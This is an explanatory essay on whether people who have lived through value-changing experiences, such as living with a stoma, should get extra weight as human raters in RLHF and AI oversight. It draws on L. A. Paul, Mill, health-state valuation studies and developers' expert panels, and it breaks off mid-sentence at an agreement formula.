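# Should people who have lived through value change have special weight in AI oversight?

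## How human judgements train AI, and the case for asking people who have changed

Companies that build AI chatbots use human judgement to shape how the chatbots behave. People compare and score answers, write the scoring standards, and test finished models for harm. Some of their judgements concern experiences that change what a person cares about, such as becoming disabled, having a child, leaving a religion or recovering from a delusion. People who have been through such a change may disagree with people who have not about which answer is better. Each side has a reason to distrust the other, because outsiders have no experience of the life in question and insiders judge it with values that the change helped to produce. Should developers take their feedback on such changes mainly from insiders?

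A woman with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might ask a chatbot whether to agree to surgery that will leave her with a permanent stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. It will change how she dresses, sleeps and travels. People do ask chatbots about diagnoses, lab results and treatments, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found earlier that year that 13% of US adults had uploaded personal medical information to an AI tool. Many people also want to hear from others who have been through the same thing. Among Americans who take health advice from social media, the most common reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences (36%), according to KFF polling reported in Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media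 for health*.

People who have a stoma can see it very differently from people who don't. In *Reactions, Reality, and Resilience in Adults with Crohn's Disease*, an interview study, the few participants who had a stoma all agreed that it had been the right option, and spoke of "freedom". Some participants without one were strongly against it after hearing stories and reading online, and preferred to put up with symptoms or drug side effects. Suppose the chatbot can give the woman either of two answers. Answer A dwells on what she would lose and advises her to put off surgery. Answer B describes how people live with a stoma and treats surgery as a reasonable choice now. Which answer she gets depends in part on who rated answers like these.

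### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's answer

The standard way to train AI on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. First, raters see two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Second, another AI system, the reward model, learns from these choices (the preference data) to predict what raters would choose. Third, the developer tunes the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers use preference data because nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer.

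The reward model itself does have a formula. In the form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, given a question x, is

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula has terms for the question and each answer, but none for the rater.

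In a hypothetical example, a hundred raters compare the two answers about the stoma. Ninety-five of them have never had one, and they split 57 to 38 in favour of A. The other five have stomas and all choose B. The total is 57 to 43, so the reward model learns to score A about 0.28 points above B, and the chatbot learns to advise people to hold out. The five votes for B only narrow the margin, and if the developer records just the majority verdict, even that effect is lost.

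Developers often keep only one verdict for each item. *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that the major public preference datasets either use a single rater per item or merge several raters' labels into one. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due to plain error. It also cites a finding that the makers of major models almost stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022. So outsiders usually can't check whether anyone who rated an answer about stomas had a stoma.

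People also influence AI training in ways other than comparing answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes paid workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Anthropic also trains the models towards the values in a written constitution. OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data for GPT-5.6. In some of the newer variants covered by *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an AI model, rather than a person, compares the answers. Where that model follows written principles, human judgement enters through whoever wrote them. Other people write rubrics, which list what earns or loses an answer marks, or sit on boards that advise the developer. "Oversight" covers all of these roles, but some have much more influence than others. A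 rater with a stoma affects one comparison, while a rubric writer with the same condition can affect every score the rubric produces.

### Value change, new facts and passing moods

A value change is a lasting change in what a person cares about, rather than in what they believe about the facts. This distinction is easier to define than to apply to real people. If the woman with Crohn's disease refuses surgery in January and wants it in June, her values may have changed, or only her beliefs about the facts.

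She may simply have learned something, for instance that the bag does not show under most clothes. In that case, she wants what she always wanted and now sees a better way to get it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats this kind of change as comparatively easy to handle, since an AI system can aim at what a person would prefer if she knew more.

A rater's scores can also differ from one day to the next without any change in values. Raters contradict themselves far more than the training pipeline allows for. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of these cases, had formed one on the spot in 14,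 and had a real attitude that was still settling in only one. On their account, a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. It also predicts what the person does and fits with their related attitudes.

Testing raters for steadiness can mistake a change in values for unreliability. If a rater preferred answer A before her surgery and answer B two years after it, a check that compares only those two dates will mark her as unreliable, though her preferences may have been perfectly steady within each period. Discarding inconsistent raters can also change the results considerably. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that a developer should follow some changes in people's moral preferences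 and ignore others, and has to understand what caused a change to decide whether to follow it.

The remaining possibility is that she now cares about different things. Privacy about her body used to matter enormously to her and now matters less, while an ordinary day out with her children matters more. L. A. Paul, a philosopher, uses the term "transformative experience" for an event that changes a person's core preferences and teaches them something they could not have known beforehand. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a change "genuine" when drift, choice or transformation alters even a well-informed person's preferences, and they argue that the new preferences are then no more informed or rational than the old ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) frames the question of which preferences an AI system should serve as a choice between past, present and future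 ones, and notes that existing methods assume a single fixed set. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

People whose values have changed have usually learned new facts as well. Someone who lives with a stoma for two years, for example, acquires both knowledge and new values, which makes it hard to decide how much weight her answer should get. Her knowledge is a good reason to ask her, but her new values are not obviously a reason to let her answer settle the matter.

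### Putting a number on a state of health

Much of the measured evidence on insiders and outsiders comes from health research, because health services must decide whose judgements to use when choosing which treatments to pay for. Researchers in this field use health-state values, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead.

The time trade-off may be the most common way to get such a value. *The time horizon matters* (Matza, Boye and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual version. An interviewer offers a choice between ten years in some state of health and a shorter time in full health, then varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two equally good. The value of the state is the time in full health divided by the time in the state. Someone who thinks eight years in full health are as good as ten with a stoma therefore gives the stoma a value of 0.8. If a respondent thinks a state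 is worse than being dead, its value is negative.

Many health services compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years, which are the value of a health state multiplied by the years spent in it. If life with badly controlled Crohn's disease has a value of 0.7, ten years of it count as 7. Ten years with a stoma count as 8 by the higher valuation and 6 by the lower, so whether surgery counts as a gain or a loss depends on whom the researcher asked.

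The time frame in the question also affects the values people give. Matza and colleagues interviewed 101 members of the public in London, who valued moderate arthritis of the hip at an average of 0.74 when the question covered ten years and 0.68 when it covered roughly their own remaining life expectancy. A gap of a few hundredths between two studies may therefore come from the method. Comparisons between patients and the public are safer when both groups answer the same question, as in *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, which gave both the same four descriptions and ten-year time frame.

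Members of the public generally give states of illness lower values than patients do, and the gap may widen for worse states, according to *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes*. Most national guidelines still require the public's values, for reasons of democratic legitimacy, and the United Kingdom has just used them again in its new value set. For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults about states that a standard questionnaire describes by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Each person valued ten states, and the worst possible state came out at −0.567, according to the plain-language summary in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. Patients describe their own health on the questionnaire, and the public's values are used to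 score their answers. NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the health service in England, has used these values since 27 August 2026, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) report in *EQ-5D population norms for England*.

This is a serious precedent against leaving such judgements to people with experience, but an imperfect one, because NICE is helping to divide a shared budget while the chatbot is advising one woman about her own body.

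### The argument in five premises

The case for giving experienced people special weight, meaning more influence over an AI system than their numbers alone would give them, can be set out like this:

1. Living through a change gives knowledge that a person cannot get in any other way.
2. Professional knowledge does not replace it.
3. Experienced people report what they know accurately.
4. The experienced people whom a developer can ask represent all those who go through the change.
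5. The values that experienced people now hold have authority to judge the change.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Raters' own comments sometimes support the claim about knowledge. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked raters to reflect on their own position as they worked, and several remarked on what they could not know about forms of discrimination they had not experienced. Their remarks are evidence of a gap in knowledge, but they do not prove that somebody else can fill it.

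A surgeon might judge life with a stoma better than a patient does, because she has seen hundreds of stomas, including the ones that went wrong, while the patient has seen only her own. Asking both to judge the same cases would test this. *What utility scores do mental health service users* took this approach with mental illness, asking service users, professionals and the public to value the same descriptions. Patients do not always side against professionals. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, patients with bowel disease gave answers from ChatGPT and from specialists similar overall scores (4.37 and 4.43 out of 5), but on treatment they preferred the specialists, 4.54 to 4.21. Their comments suggested that they liked the shorter, more focused answers. These patients had lived with the disease but not necessarily with a stoma, and the argument concerns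 people who have lived through the particular change they are judging.

The testimony of people who have changed may be inaccurate, and it may also be unrepresentative. A woman who says her stoma gave her a better life may misremember how bad things were before it, or may now mean something different by "better". She also agreed to be interviewed, and patients who didn't may feel differently. Some participants in the Crohn's study had needed emergency surgery and never had the option of trying anything else, so their approval is weak evidence about surgery for someone who still has drugs to try.

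Even if all of those worries went away and every person with a stoma answered with perfect recall, they would still be judging the surgery by the values they hold after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* raises this difficulty through a character called Alice, whose preferences an AI system has influenced and whose earlier self would have been horrified by the result. Surgery is not manipulation, but in both cases the verdict depends on whether the change is judged by the values held before it or after it, and more data about stomas will not settle which to use.

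### Main source, extra weight or guaranteed voice

The premises could support any of three conclusions. The strongest is that experienced people should be the main source of feedback on the change, so a developer who wants to know which answer about stomas is better would ask people who have stomas. A weaker conclusion is that everyone's judgements should count, but those of experienced people should get extra weight. With the hundred invented raters above, counting each of the five with stomas four times would be enough to turn 57 to 43 for answer A into 58 to 57 for answer B. The weakest conclusion is that some experienced people must take part, perhaps as raters or as reviewers of a rubric, with no promise that their view will prevail.

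The three proposals need different amounts of support. Making experienced people the main source requires all five premises at close to full strength, because nobody else's judgement is left to correct a skewed sample or a rosy memory. Giving them extra weight is defensible even if their reports contain some error, since other raters still count, but the size of the weight must be justified, because counting a judgement four times is a very different policy from counting it forty times. Guaranteeing them a voice requires little beyond the claim that experience teaches something that outsiders and professionals tend to miss, and does not require their present values to have any special authority. British health valuation already gives patients something close to this, since they describe their own condition while the public sets its value.

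Even the weakest conclusion, that people who have changed should have a guaranteed voice among raters, would require a change in practice. If a developer reserves five of every hundred rater places for people with stomas but records only the majority's choice, including them will usually make no difference to the model. A guaranteed voice would require at least that datasets keep each rater's judgement separately, as Xu and colleagues recommend.

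## What can be known only by living through a change

Most people with a stoma remember life without one, while people who have never had a stoma know only life without it. John Stuart Mill relied on a similar asymmetry in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he proposed judging which of two kinds of pleasure is better by asking people who have had both. If all or almost all of those "competently acquainted" with two pleasures decidedly prefer one, that one is the more valuable, according to the passage that Gibbs (1986) discusses in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*. They must prefer it so strongly that no amount of the lesser pleasure would make up for losing it, which *Liberty and the Higher Pleasures* (2008) calls a lexical preference. Where the judges disagree, Mill accepts the majority's verdict. In his best-known illustration, retold on the website The Great Thinkers, a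 human being can judge between the life of Socrates and the life of a satisfied pig, and the pig cannot, because only the human has had both sorts of pleasure.

Mill's rule would reverse the result of the hypothetical vote about the stoma, because it would exclude the ninety-five raters who have never had one, and the other five all chose answer B. Excluding them is justified only if outsiders cannot learn what insiders know and insiders can still appreciate the life they left.

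### The vampire case

L. A. Paul's work is the best-known recent defence of the idea that outsiders cannot know. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine a single chance to become a vampire. The reader's friends have all become vampires. They love it and would never go back, but they cannot explain what it is like to someone who is still human. Paul argues that the reader can't choose by comparing the two lives from the inside, because the reader can't know what a vampire's life is like before becoming one. She also distrusts the friends' advice because they now have the preferences of vampires.

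Paul divides transformative experience into an epistemic part, the new knowledge, and a personal part, the change in core preferences. One can occur without the other. A first taste of durian, a pungent Asian fruit, is usually transformative only in the epistemic sense, since the eater learns a taste but keeps her core preferences. Becoming a vampire is transformative in both senses, since the vampire also comes to judge by a different standard. Only the personal part is a value change.

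Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, applies the idea to having a first child. She starts from the usual model of rational choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest expected value:

expected value of an option = sum over its outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's fictional scientist, who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul adds that she therefore can't assign a value to the experience, because she doesn't know whether she will find it joyful or frightening, or how intensely. A cautious rule, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case, doesn't help, because applying it also requires assigning values. Prospective parents do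 know some things, such as what a child costs, but the unknown part might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything they know.

### What other people can tell an outsider

Several philosophers think Paul moves too quickly from not knowing what an experience is like to not knowing how good it is. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) point out that people who have never spent a year in solitary confinement still know it would be bad. They also imagine a funfair attraction, the Mystery Closet, that gives visitors a very rare experience. Thousands have gone in and all of them greatly valued it, so a newcomer has excellent reason to expect to value it too, even with no idea of what is inside. Harman (2015) makes the same point with two mysterious boxes in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. Everyone who opens the first reports something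 wonderful and seems more fulfilled afterwards, while everyone who opens the second reports something horrible and seems lastingly less happy.

Testimony about real changes is rarely unanimous, but mixed testimony can still go into the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 people with stomas give their life a value of 0.8 and the other 20 give theirs 0.5. A woman who cannot imagine living with a stoma can still calculate the expected value of having one as 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. If she values her present life with Crohn's disease at 0.7, surgery has a slightly higher expected value. Dougherty and colleagues would say that she doesn't know which experience she will have, and that decision theory is meant to handle that kind of ignorance.

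She can also learn by watching. Anyone who sees a dog running around on a beach can tell that it is enjoying itself, even though nobody knows what it is like to be a dog. And she can reason from similar experiences of her own. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that a kindergarten teacher who loves being around children has some grounds for expecting to enjoy parenthood, even if he can't know everything about what it would be like.

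Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that outsiders may need even less than this. How an experience feels depends on what happens and on what the person is like. Someone with unusually sensitive taste buds who knows that people like her tend to dislike strong flavours can predict that she won't enjoy Vegemite, a very salty spread, without knowing how it tastes or how much she will dislike it. Sharadin thinks the same is true of changes of character, because they mostly follow patterns too. A selfish man who adopts a puppy, for example, may become less selfish, but he won't become completely selfless. Knowing only whether an experience will be good or bad is enough if, as Paul suggests, that one fact outweighs all the others. It isn't enough for the woman with Crohn's disease, who has to choose between two tolerable lives and needs to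 know roughly how good each one is.

Harman also denies that parenthood is as unknowable as Paul claims. She had a sister seven years younger, whom she sometimes loved in a parental way, and a close friend who had a baby before she did. When her own child arrived, loving it felt much as she had imagined. Paul replies, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Transformative Experience*, that Harman may already have had the relevant experience, in which case parenthood did not transform her. This protects the theory, but if anyone who knew beforehand was not transformed, then having been through a change is a poor test of who has the knowledge. A man who changed his wife's stoma bag for years may know more about life with a stoma than someone who had one for six weeks.

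There is a little evidence on how well people predict their own reactions. *Transformative Experience* (Villiger 2024), a review of the debate, cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. That counts against any special barrier to predicting how a transformative outcome will feel, though people might be equally bad at both kinds of prediction.

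A more practical difficulty is knowing whose testimony applies. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss about childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't ruled out declining one doesn't know that her own chance of a miraculous experience is 50%. The result from the invented stoma figures also depends on whose testimony is used. If only half the people whose disease resembles the patient's rate their lives at 0.8 and the rest at 0.5, the expected value falls to 0.65 and surgery no longer looks worthwhile.

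### What only experience teaches

Paul (2019) concedes part of this in *Reply to Symposiasts*, agreeing that expert advice can tell people how much they would value an outcome they haven't experienced. She was answering the psychologist Paul Bloom, whose *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019) is a dialogue about how far data from other people should guide the choice. But she argues that such advice doesn't tell people what the experience would be like. She could tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if an operation gives him sight, and he might be right to believe her, but he still wouldn't know what green looks like. She thinks this matters because big changes also bring losses. The man would probably lose some of his skill at getting around, and his relationships would change. Knowing what he would gain could help him see why those losses are worth accepting, or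 why they aren't.

So the replies succeed only for some questions. An outsider can learn from a good survey how many people are glad of their stoma after two years, how often the bag leaks, and whether people go back to work. It is much harder for her to judge whether a particular description of living with a stoma is accurate, because she can check it only against other descriptions.

Some of what insiders know falls between these two. Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher whom the *Stanford Encyclopedia* discusses, thinks the trouble is often just that our imaginations are poor and the important details never occur to us. Few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach, but we can understand this without being giraffes once someone points it out. Insiders find such details through experience, but they can pass them on in a sentence.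 For example, a person with a stoma might notice that answer A and answer B both leave out something that shapes every working day, and any rater could then see that the omission mattered.

People who have lived through a change can't always convey what they learned from it. The Templeton Foundation's *Pregnant Pause* recounts that when the philosopher Fiona Woollard became pregnant, she found that most of the philosophical writing on abortion failed to convey what pregnancy is like. She also struggled to explain her new understanding to people who had never been pregnant. Sometimes listeners lack the concepts to understand what they hear. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Elizabeth Barnes, who writes on disability, argues that "brave inspiration" is a ready-made way for disabled people to see themselves, while the idea of thriving in an unconventional body is much less available.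 Raters who know only the first idea might well reward a chatbot for calling a disabled user inspiring and mark down an answer that treats her life as ordinary.

Paul's practical conclusion supports giving some special weight to people who have lived through value change. She thinks we should trust the judgements of people whose experiences are closed to us more than our own imaginations would suggest, because they may know something about the nature of those experiences that we don't. Failing to do so can be an injustice to them, as when families don't believe a depressed relative's account of depression, an example Arpaly also uses.

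But the same theory gives much less support to letting insiders decide what the woman with Crohn's disease should do. Paul writes that the choice of what kind of person to be "isn't something that experts, or even other people, should decide for you." Vampires' testimony shows only that vampires like being vampires. People who have had a lobotomy may seem contented too, she notes, which is no reason to have one. She proposes that people choose according to whether they want to discover who they would become. Villiger reports that this proposal was not popular with other philosophers, partly because it doesn't help someone choosing between two unfamiliar lives. If Paul is right, though, raters with stomas are more useful for judging whether an answer describes life with a stoma well than for judging whether it should recommend surgery.

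Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form than "only people who have changed can know". Living through a change acquaints people with it in a way that books and surveys can't. It also gives them verdicts and practical details, which others can learn from them. None of the replies to Paul removes the need for experienced people, because the survey figures and the testimony have to come from them.

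### Whether one person can know both lives

Mill's rule also needs judges who can still appreciate both sides. The philosophers David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) showed how demanding this is in their criticisms of full-information accounts of the good. On these accounts, what is good for a person is whatever she would want for herself if she fully understood every life open to her. Reading about those lives would not be enough. Villiger quotes Sobel's observation that experience can make a person grasp the "import" of facts she already knew. So the ideal judge would seem to need to live all the lives and then compare them.

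Suppose a judge lives several lives one after another and remembers each. The order will affect what she makes of them, since a quiet life feels different after a war than after another quiet life. She also could not experience some lives. Part of what it is like to be a sheltered believer is never having seriously doubted, and a judge who remembers ten years as an atheist cannot have that experience. Suppose instead that she forgets each life before she starts the next and gets all the memories back at the end. Her memories of other lives no longer affect how she experiences each one, but she has to absorb many conflicting outlooks at once, and there is no particular reason to trust her reaction. Rosati also argued that how a life strikes someone depends on her temperament and concerns, and that the traits that let her appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another.

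Real raters have lived two lives rather than thousands, but they have always lived them in a particular order. The woman with Crohn's disease would compare her stoma with years of pain and urgency, while someone who got a stoma after a car accident would compare it with good health. Both are competently acquainted with life before and after, but they could easily give the same kind of stoma very different scores.

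The loss of the earlier outlook is harder to correct for. A woman who left a strict church at thirty can remember the services and recite what she believed, but she may no longer be able to feel why any of it mattered. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that when outlooks differ too much, people lose the ability to take up the other perspective, even one they once held, much as adults marvel that they ever believed in Santa Claus. Even if her memory is accurate, she may be comparing a life she sees from the inside with one she now sees only from the outside, like the raters Mill's rule was supposed to exclude.

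Mill partly saw the problem. He knew that some people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures give them up for idleness, which looks like evidence against his ranking. He replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, and doubted that anyone who remained "equally susceptible" to both kinds had ever calmly preferred the lower. This makes his rule stricter than it first appears, because having once known both lives isn't enough to qualify someone as a judge. It also makes the rule easy to abuse. A church could disqualify everyone who leaves by saying they have lost the capacity for faith, and former members could disqualify those who stay by saying they never developed the capacity for doubt.

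People must vary a great deal in how much of their old outlook they keep. Many people with stomas can surely still feel why someone would dread having one, while a convert may find her old life baffling. A developer could test for this by asking experienced raters to write the best case for the answer they reject, then asking people who favour that answer whether they recognise their own reasons in it. The developer could also consult people who have changed twice, such as patients whose temporary stomas have been reversed, because they have made the comparison in both directions. If they agreed with people who still have a stoma, that would be some evidence that the verdict did not come from the order in which people had lived with and without one.

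### Changes that nobody has been through

Paul has raised a related problem about training AI on human feedback. In 2022 she questioned Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, after he gave a talk at Yale. *A philosopher's critique of RLHF*, a forum post from November of that year, includes a transcript of the exchange. Christian had described an early experiment in which people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. Paul observed that this worked because the raters knew what a backflip was. She worried about entirely new kinds of event, such as the internet or a pandemic. People describe such things badly before they arrive, and their arrival can change so much that earlier judgements of which outcome is better no longer hold.

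Christian agreed, and talked about building AI systems that know how uncertain they are. Paul replied that she meant something else. An AI system may be unsure whether an event is A, B or C, but it may also meet an event that fits none of its categories. Villiger mentions a similar idea from decision theory, "awareness growth", in which a person's list of possible outcomes gets longer. This is awkward for the reward model because its formula has no term for the date, so a preference that raters expressed before the event counts the same as one they would express afterwards.

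Commenters on the post disagreed about how serious this was. One did not see it as a criticism of human feedback, since developers can use the same method to train a model to ask questions when it is confused about what people want. The post's author replied that the model would also have to know when to be confused. Developers could expose it to many extreme and unexpected events in training, but the author knew of nobody doing so at the time. Another commenter thought novelty was only part of the problem, because many different patterns of behaviour will fit any amount of feedback equally well, yet differ in situations that the training never covered.

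The commenter whose reply bears most directly on value change distinguished two reasons an AI system may not know what a person wants. She may have an answer that the system hasn't found, or her preferences so far may be compatible with several futures, and choosing one of them partly settles what she will come to prefer. The commenter warned that a system that treats the second situation like the first will resolve it in ways we would not approve of. That seems right, and it limits how much the proposal about asking questions can do, because the woman may not have an answer yet.

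When a change is new, nobody has lived through it, so there are no experienced people to give special weight to. For instance, no adult today has grown up with an AI companion from infancy, so no rater can say from experience whether a chatbot should encourage a four-year-old to treat it as her best friend. Nor can anyone report on having a sense that no human has had before. Most of the outsiders' methods fail too, because testimony and observation both depend on somebody having undergone the change. So do the regularities that Sharadin relies on. For example, we can predict how having a puppy will change a selfish man only because other selfish men have had puppies.

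The remaining method is to reason from similar experiences. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports research by Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) on how people do this. Someone who knows red and green grapes can sensibly guess what an unfamiliar yellow one will taste like. Paul warns that the resemblance has to be close and that the person must have had the similar experience herself. In an example she takes from the philosopher David Lewis, being told that Vegemite is a bit like Marmite doesn't help someone who has tasted neither. The person must also judge correctly that the new thing is of the same kind as the familiar ones, which is in doubt when an event fits no existing category.

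Experience of one change probably applies in part to a similar one. If an implant gave people a new sense, people who were born deaf and later received cochlear implants could describe what it is like to depend on a device, learn to interpret its signals and find that a community they belonged to now sees them differently, all of which seems likely to recur. They don't know what the new sense would be like, and their judgment of whether it was worth having would be little better than anyone else's. In the case of the child with an AI companion, adults who have become attached to a chatbot could describe the attachment and what happened when an update changed the chatbot. But they formed their first friendships with other children, so they can't say what it would be like not to have done so.

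People who have lived through similar changes are therefore better placed to say what a good answer should mention than which answer is right. Developers can't ask people with direct experience until some exist, and by then the technology may have altered what those people want. The Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a podcast episode with Paul, discusses this problem for social media. A developer who records the date of every judgement could at least compare earlier judgements with later ones to see which the change had overturned.

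## How experienced people and professionals compare as judges

When a change is common, some people help others through it for a living. A stoma nurse may look after hundreds of patients without ever having a stoma herself. If she can tell a developer everything her patients could, premise 2 is false, and there is little need to recruit patients as raters.

In 1976 the sociologist Thomasina Borkman gave the name "experiential knowledge" to "wisdom and know-how gained from personal participation in a phenomenon" (quoted in *Experiential Authority in a Social Model Organization*, 1998). She thought such knowledge was usually concrete and specific, but limited, because one person's experience is only "more or less representative" of what others with the same problem go through. Professionals learn from training and from seeing many cases, so they are better placed to know how much cases differ.

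Suppose one stoma patient in fifty gets a particular serious complication. If a developer recruits five raters with stomas, there is about a 90% chance that none of them has had it. A nurse who has followed 300 patients will have seen it about six times, and may know which patients are most at risk. She knows less about her patients' daily lives, because she sees them in a clinic, often when something has gone wrong. She has never sat through a quiet meeting worrying that her bag would make a noise. Patients can tell her about experiences like this, but she learns only what they think to mention.

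Some people have both kinds of knowledge, such as surgeons who have stomas and addiction counsellors who used to be addicted. But most professionals have not been through the changes they work with, and most people who have been through such a change have seen few other cases up close.

### Doctors, patients and the value of a stoma

*Whose utilities for decision analysis?* (Boyd, 1990) provides some direct evidence on whether doctors judge a stoma as patients do. It asked five groups to value life with a colostomy, a stoma made from the large bowel. Two groups were patients with rectal cancer, one with colostomies from surgery and one treated with radiotherapy who had none. The third group was physicians and surgeons who specialised in the disease, and the other two were healthy people outside the health professions. All five groups worked from the same description of a colostomy and its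 effects on patients' lives.

One of the methods was the standard gamble. The respondent imagines a choice between life with a colostomy and a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them. The value of life with a colostomy is the chance of success at which the two options seem equally good. Someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to be rid of the colostomy gives life with it a value of 0.9.

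Patients with colostomies and doctors both gave significantly higher values than the patients who had no colostomy. Boyd then used these values in a simplified choice between surgery, which leaves a colostomy, and radiotherapy, which does not. How good each treatment looked depended substantially on whose values were used.

This is a problem for premise 2. The doctors had no colostomies, yet their ratings were closer to those of people who did than were the ratings of radiotherapy patients with the same cancer. Seeing many cases seems to have taught the doctors something that having the disease had not taught these patients. But both groups had reasons to be biased. Some of the doctors were surgeons, whose operations create colostomies, so they had a reason to think well of the result, while the radiotherapy patients had a reason to be glad they had avoided one. Similar ratings can also rest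 on different reasons. A surgeon might give a high rating because few of his patients complain, and a patient might give the same rating because she can swim again, but only the patient's reason would help somebody write a good answer for the woman with Crohn's disease.

People with experience of a stoma also disagree with each other. According to *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, people whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with a stoma 0.20 lower than people who still had one. Patients and the public don't always differ, either. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, patients gave significantly higher values than the public to the two states with mild bowel disease, but not to the severe ones. A developer who only wanted a number for how bad a stoma is might do about as well asking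 specialists as asking patients.

### Whom AI companies ask

AI companies mostly consult professionals. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It also reported that responses failing to meet the company's own standard of desired behaviour had fallen by 65–80%. By August 2026 the number of experts had passed 260, according to OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026).

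The August announcement also calls it "essential" that people with lived experience shape the work. OpenAI plans to bring together teenagers, families, clinicians and school psychologists to discuss how young people use AI and where existing support fails them. "Lived experience" is used broadly here to include what parents and teachers have seen. The announcement specifies how many experts will be involved but not how many people with lived experience, and it doesn't explain what will happen if the two groups disagree.

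Anthropic has gone a little further towards including people who have had the experience in question. In December 2025 it said it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is convening clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Their guidance is meant to inform how Anthropic trains and evaluates its model Claude.

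In both cases the experienced people are advisers, so their influence will depend on whether their advice ends up in something like a rubric. Clinicians often have a more direct role. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes developers of the best-known models employing psychologists and psychiatrists to score the safety of chatbots' answers, so that the scores can guide further training.

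Academic tests of chatbots rely on clinicians too. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests how chatbots handle conversations with adolescents about mental health, drew on twelve US clinicians with a median of nine years' experience. The researchers hired seven of them from more than 100 applicants. They required a clinical licence and direct work with adolescents, interviewed 19 people, and chose after a paid trial in which candidates wrote and reviewed scenarios. It is hard to imagine selecting experienced people as thoroughly, partly because there is no licence to show that someone has recovered from depression.

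Some tests draw on patients' experience but leave the judging to professionals. Georgia Tech researchers led by Munmun De Choudhury collected questions from Reddit about the side effects of psychiatric drugs. They scored nine AI models by how closely their answers resembled those of psychiatrists and psychiatry students, and found that the models matched the clinicians' tone better than their practical advice. This division of labour is similar to the one in British health valuation, and it makes sense for side effects because whether a tremor needs urgent attention is a medical question.

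### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Relying on clinicians would be simpler if they agreed with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested clinicians' agreement in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. The researchers wrote prompts in the voices of people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and eating disorders, and collected 360 answers from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scoring guide and practising on examples. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity of possible harm, correctness, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot set out its limits. They did not know which model wrote each answer.

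The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining error)

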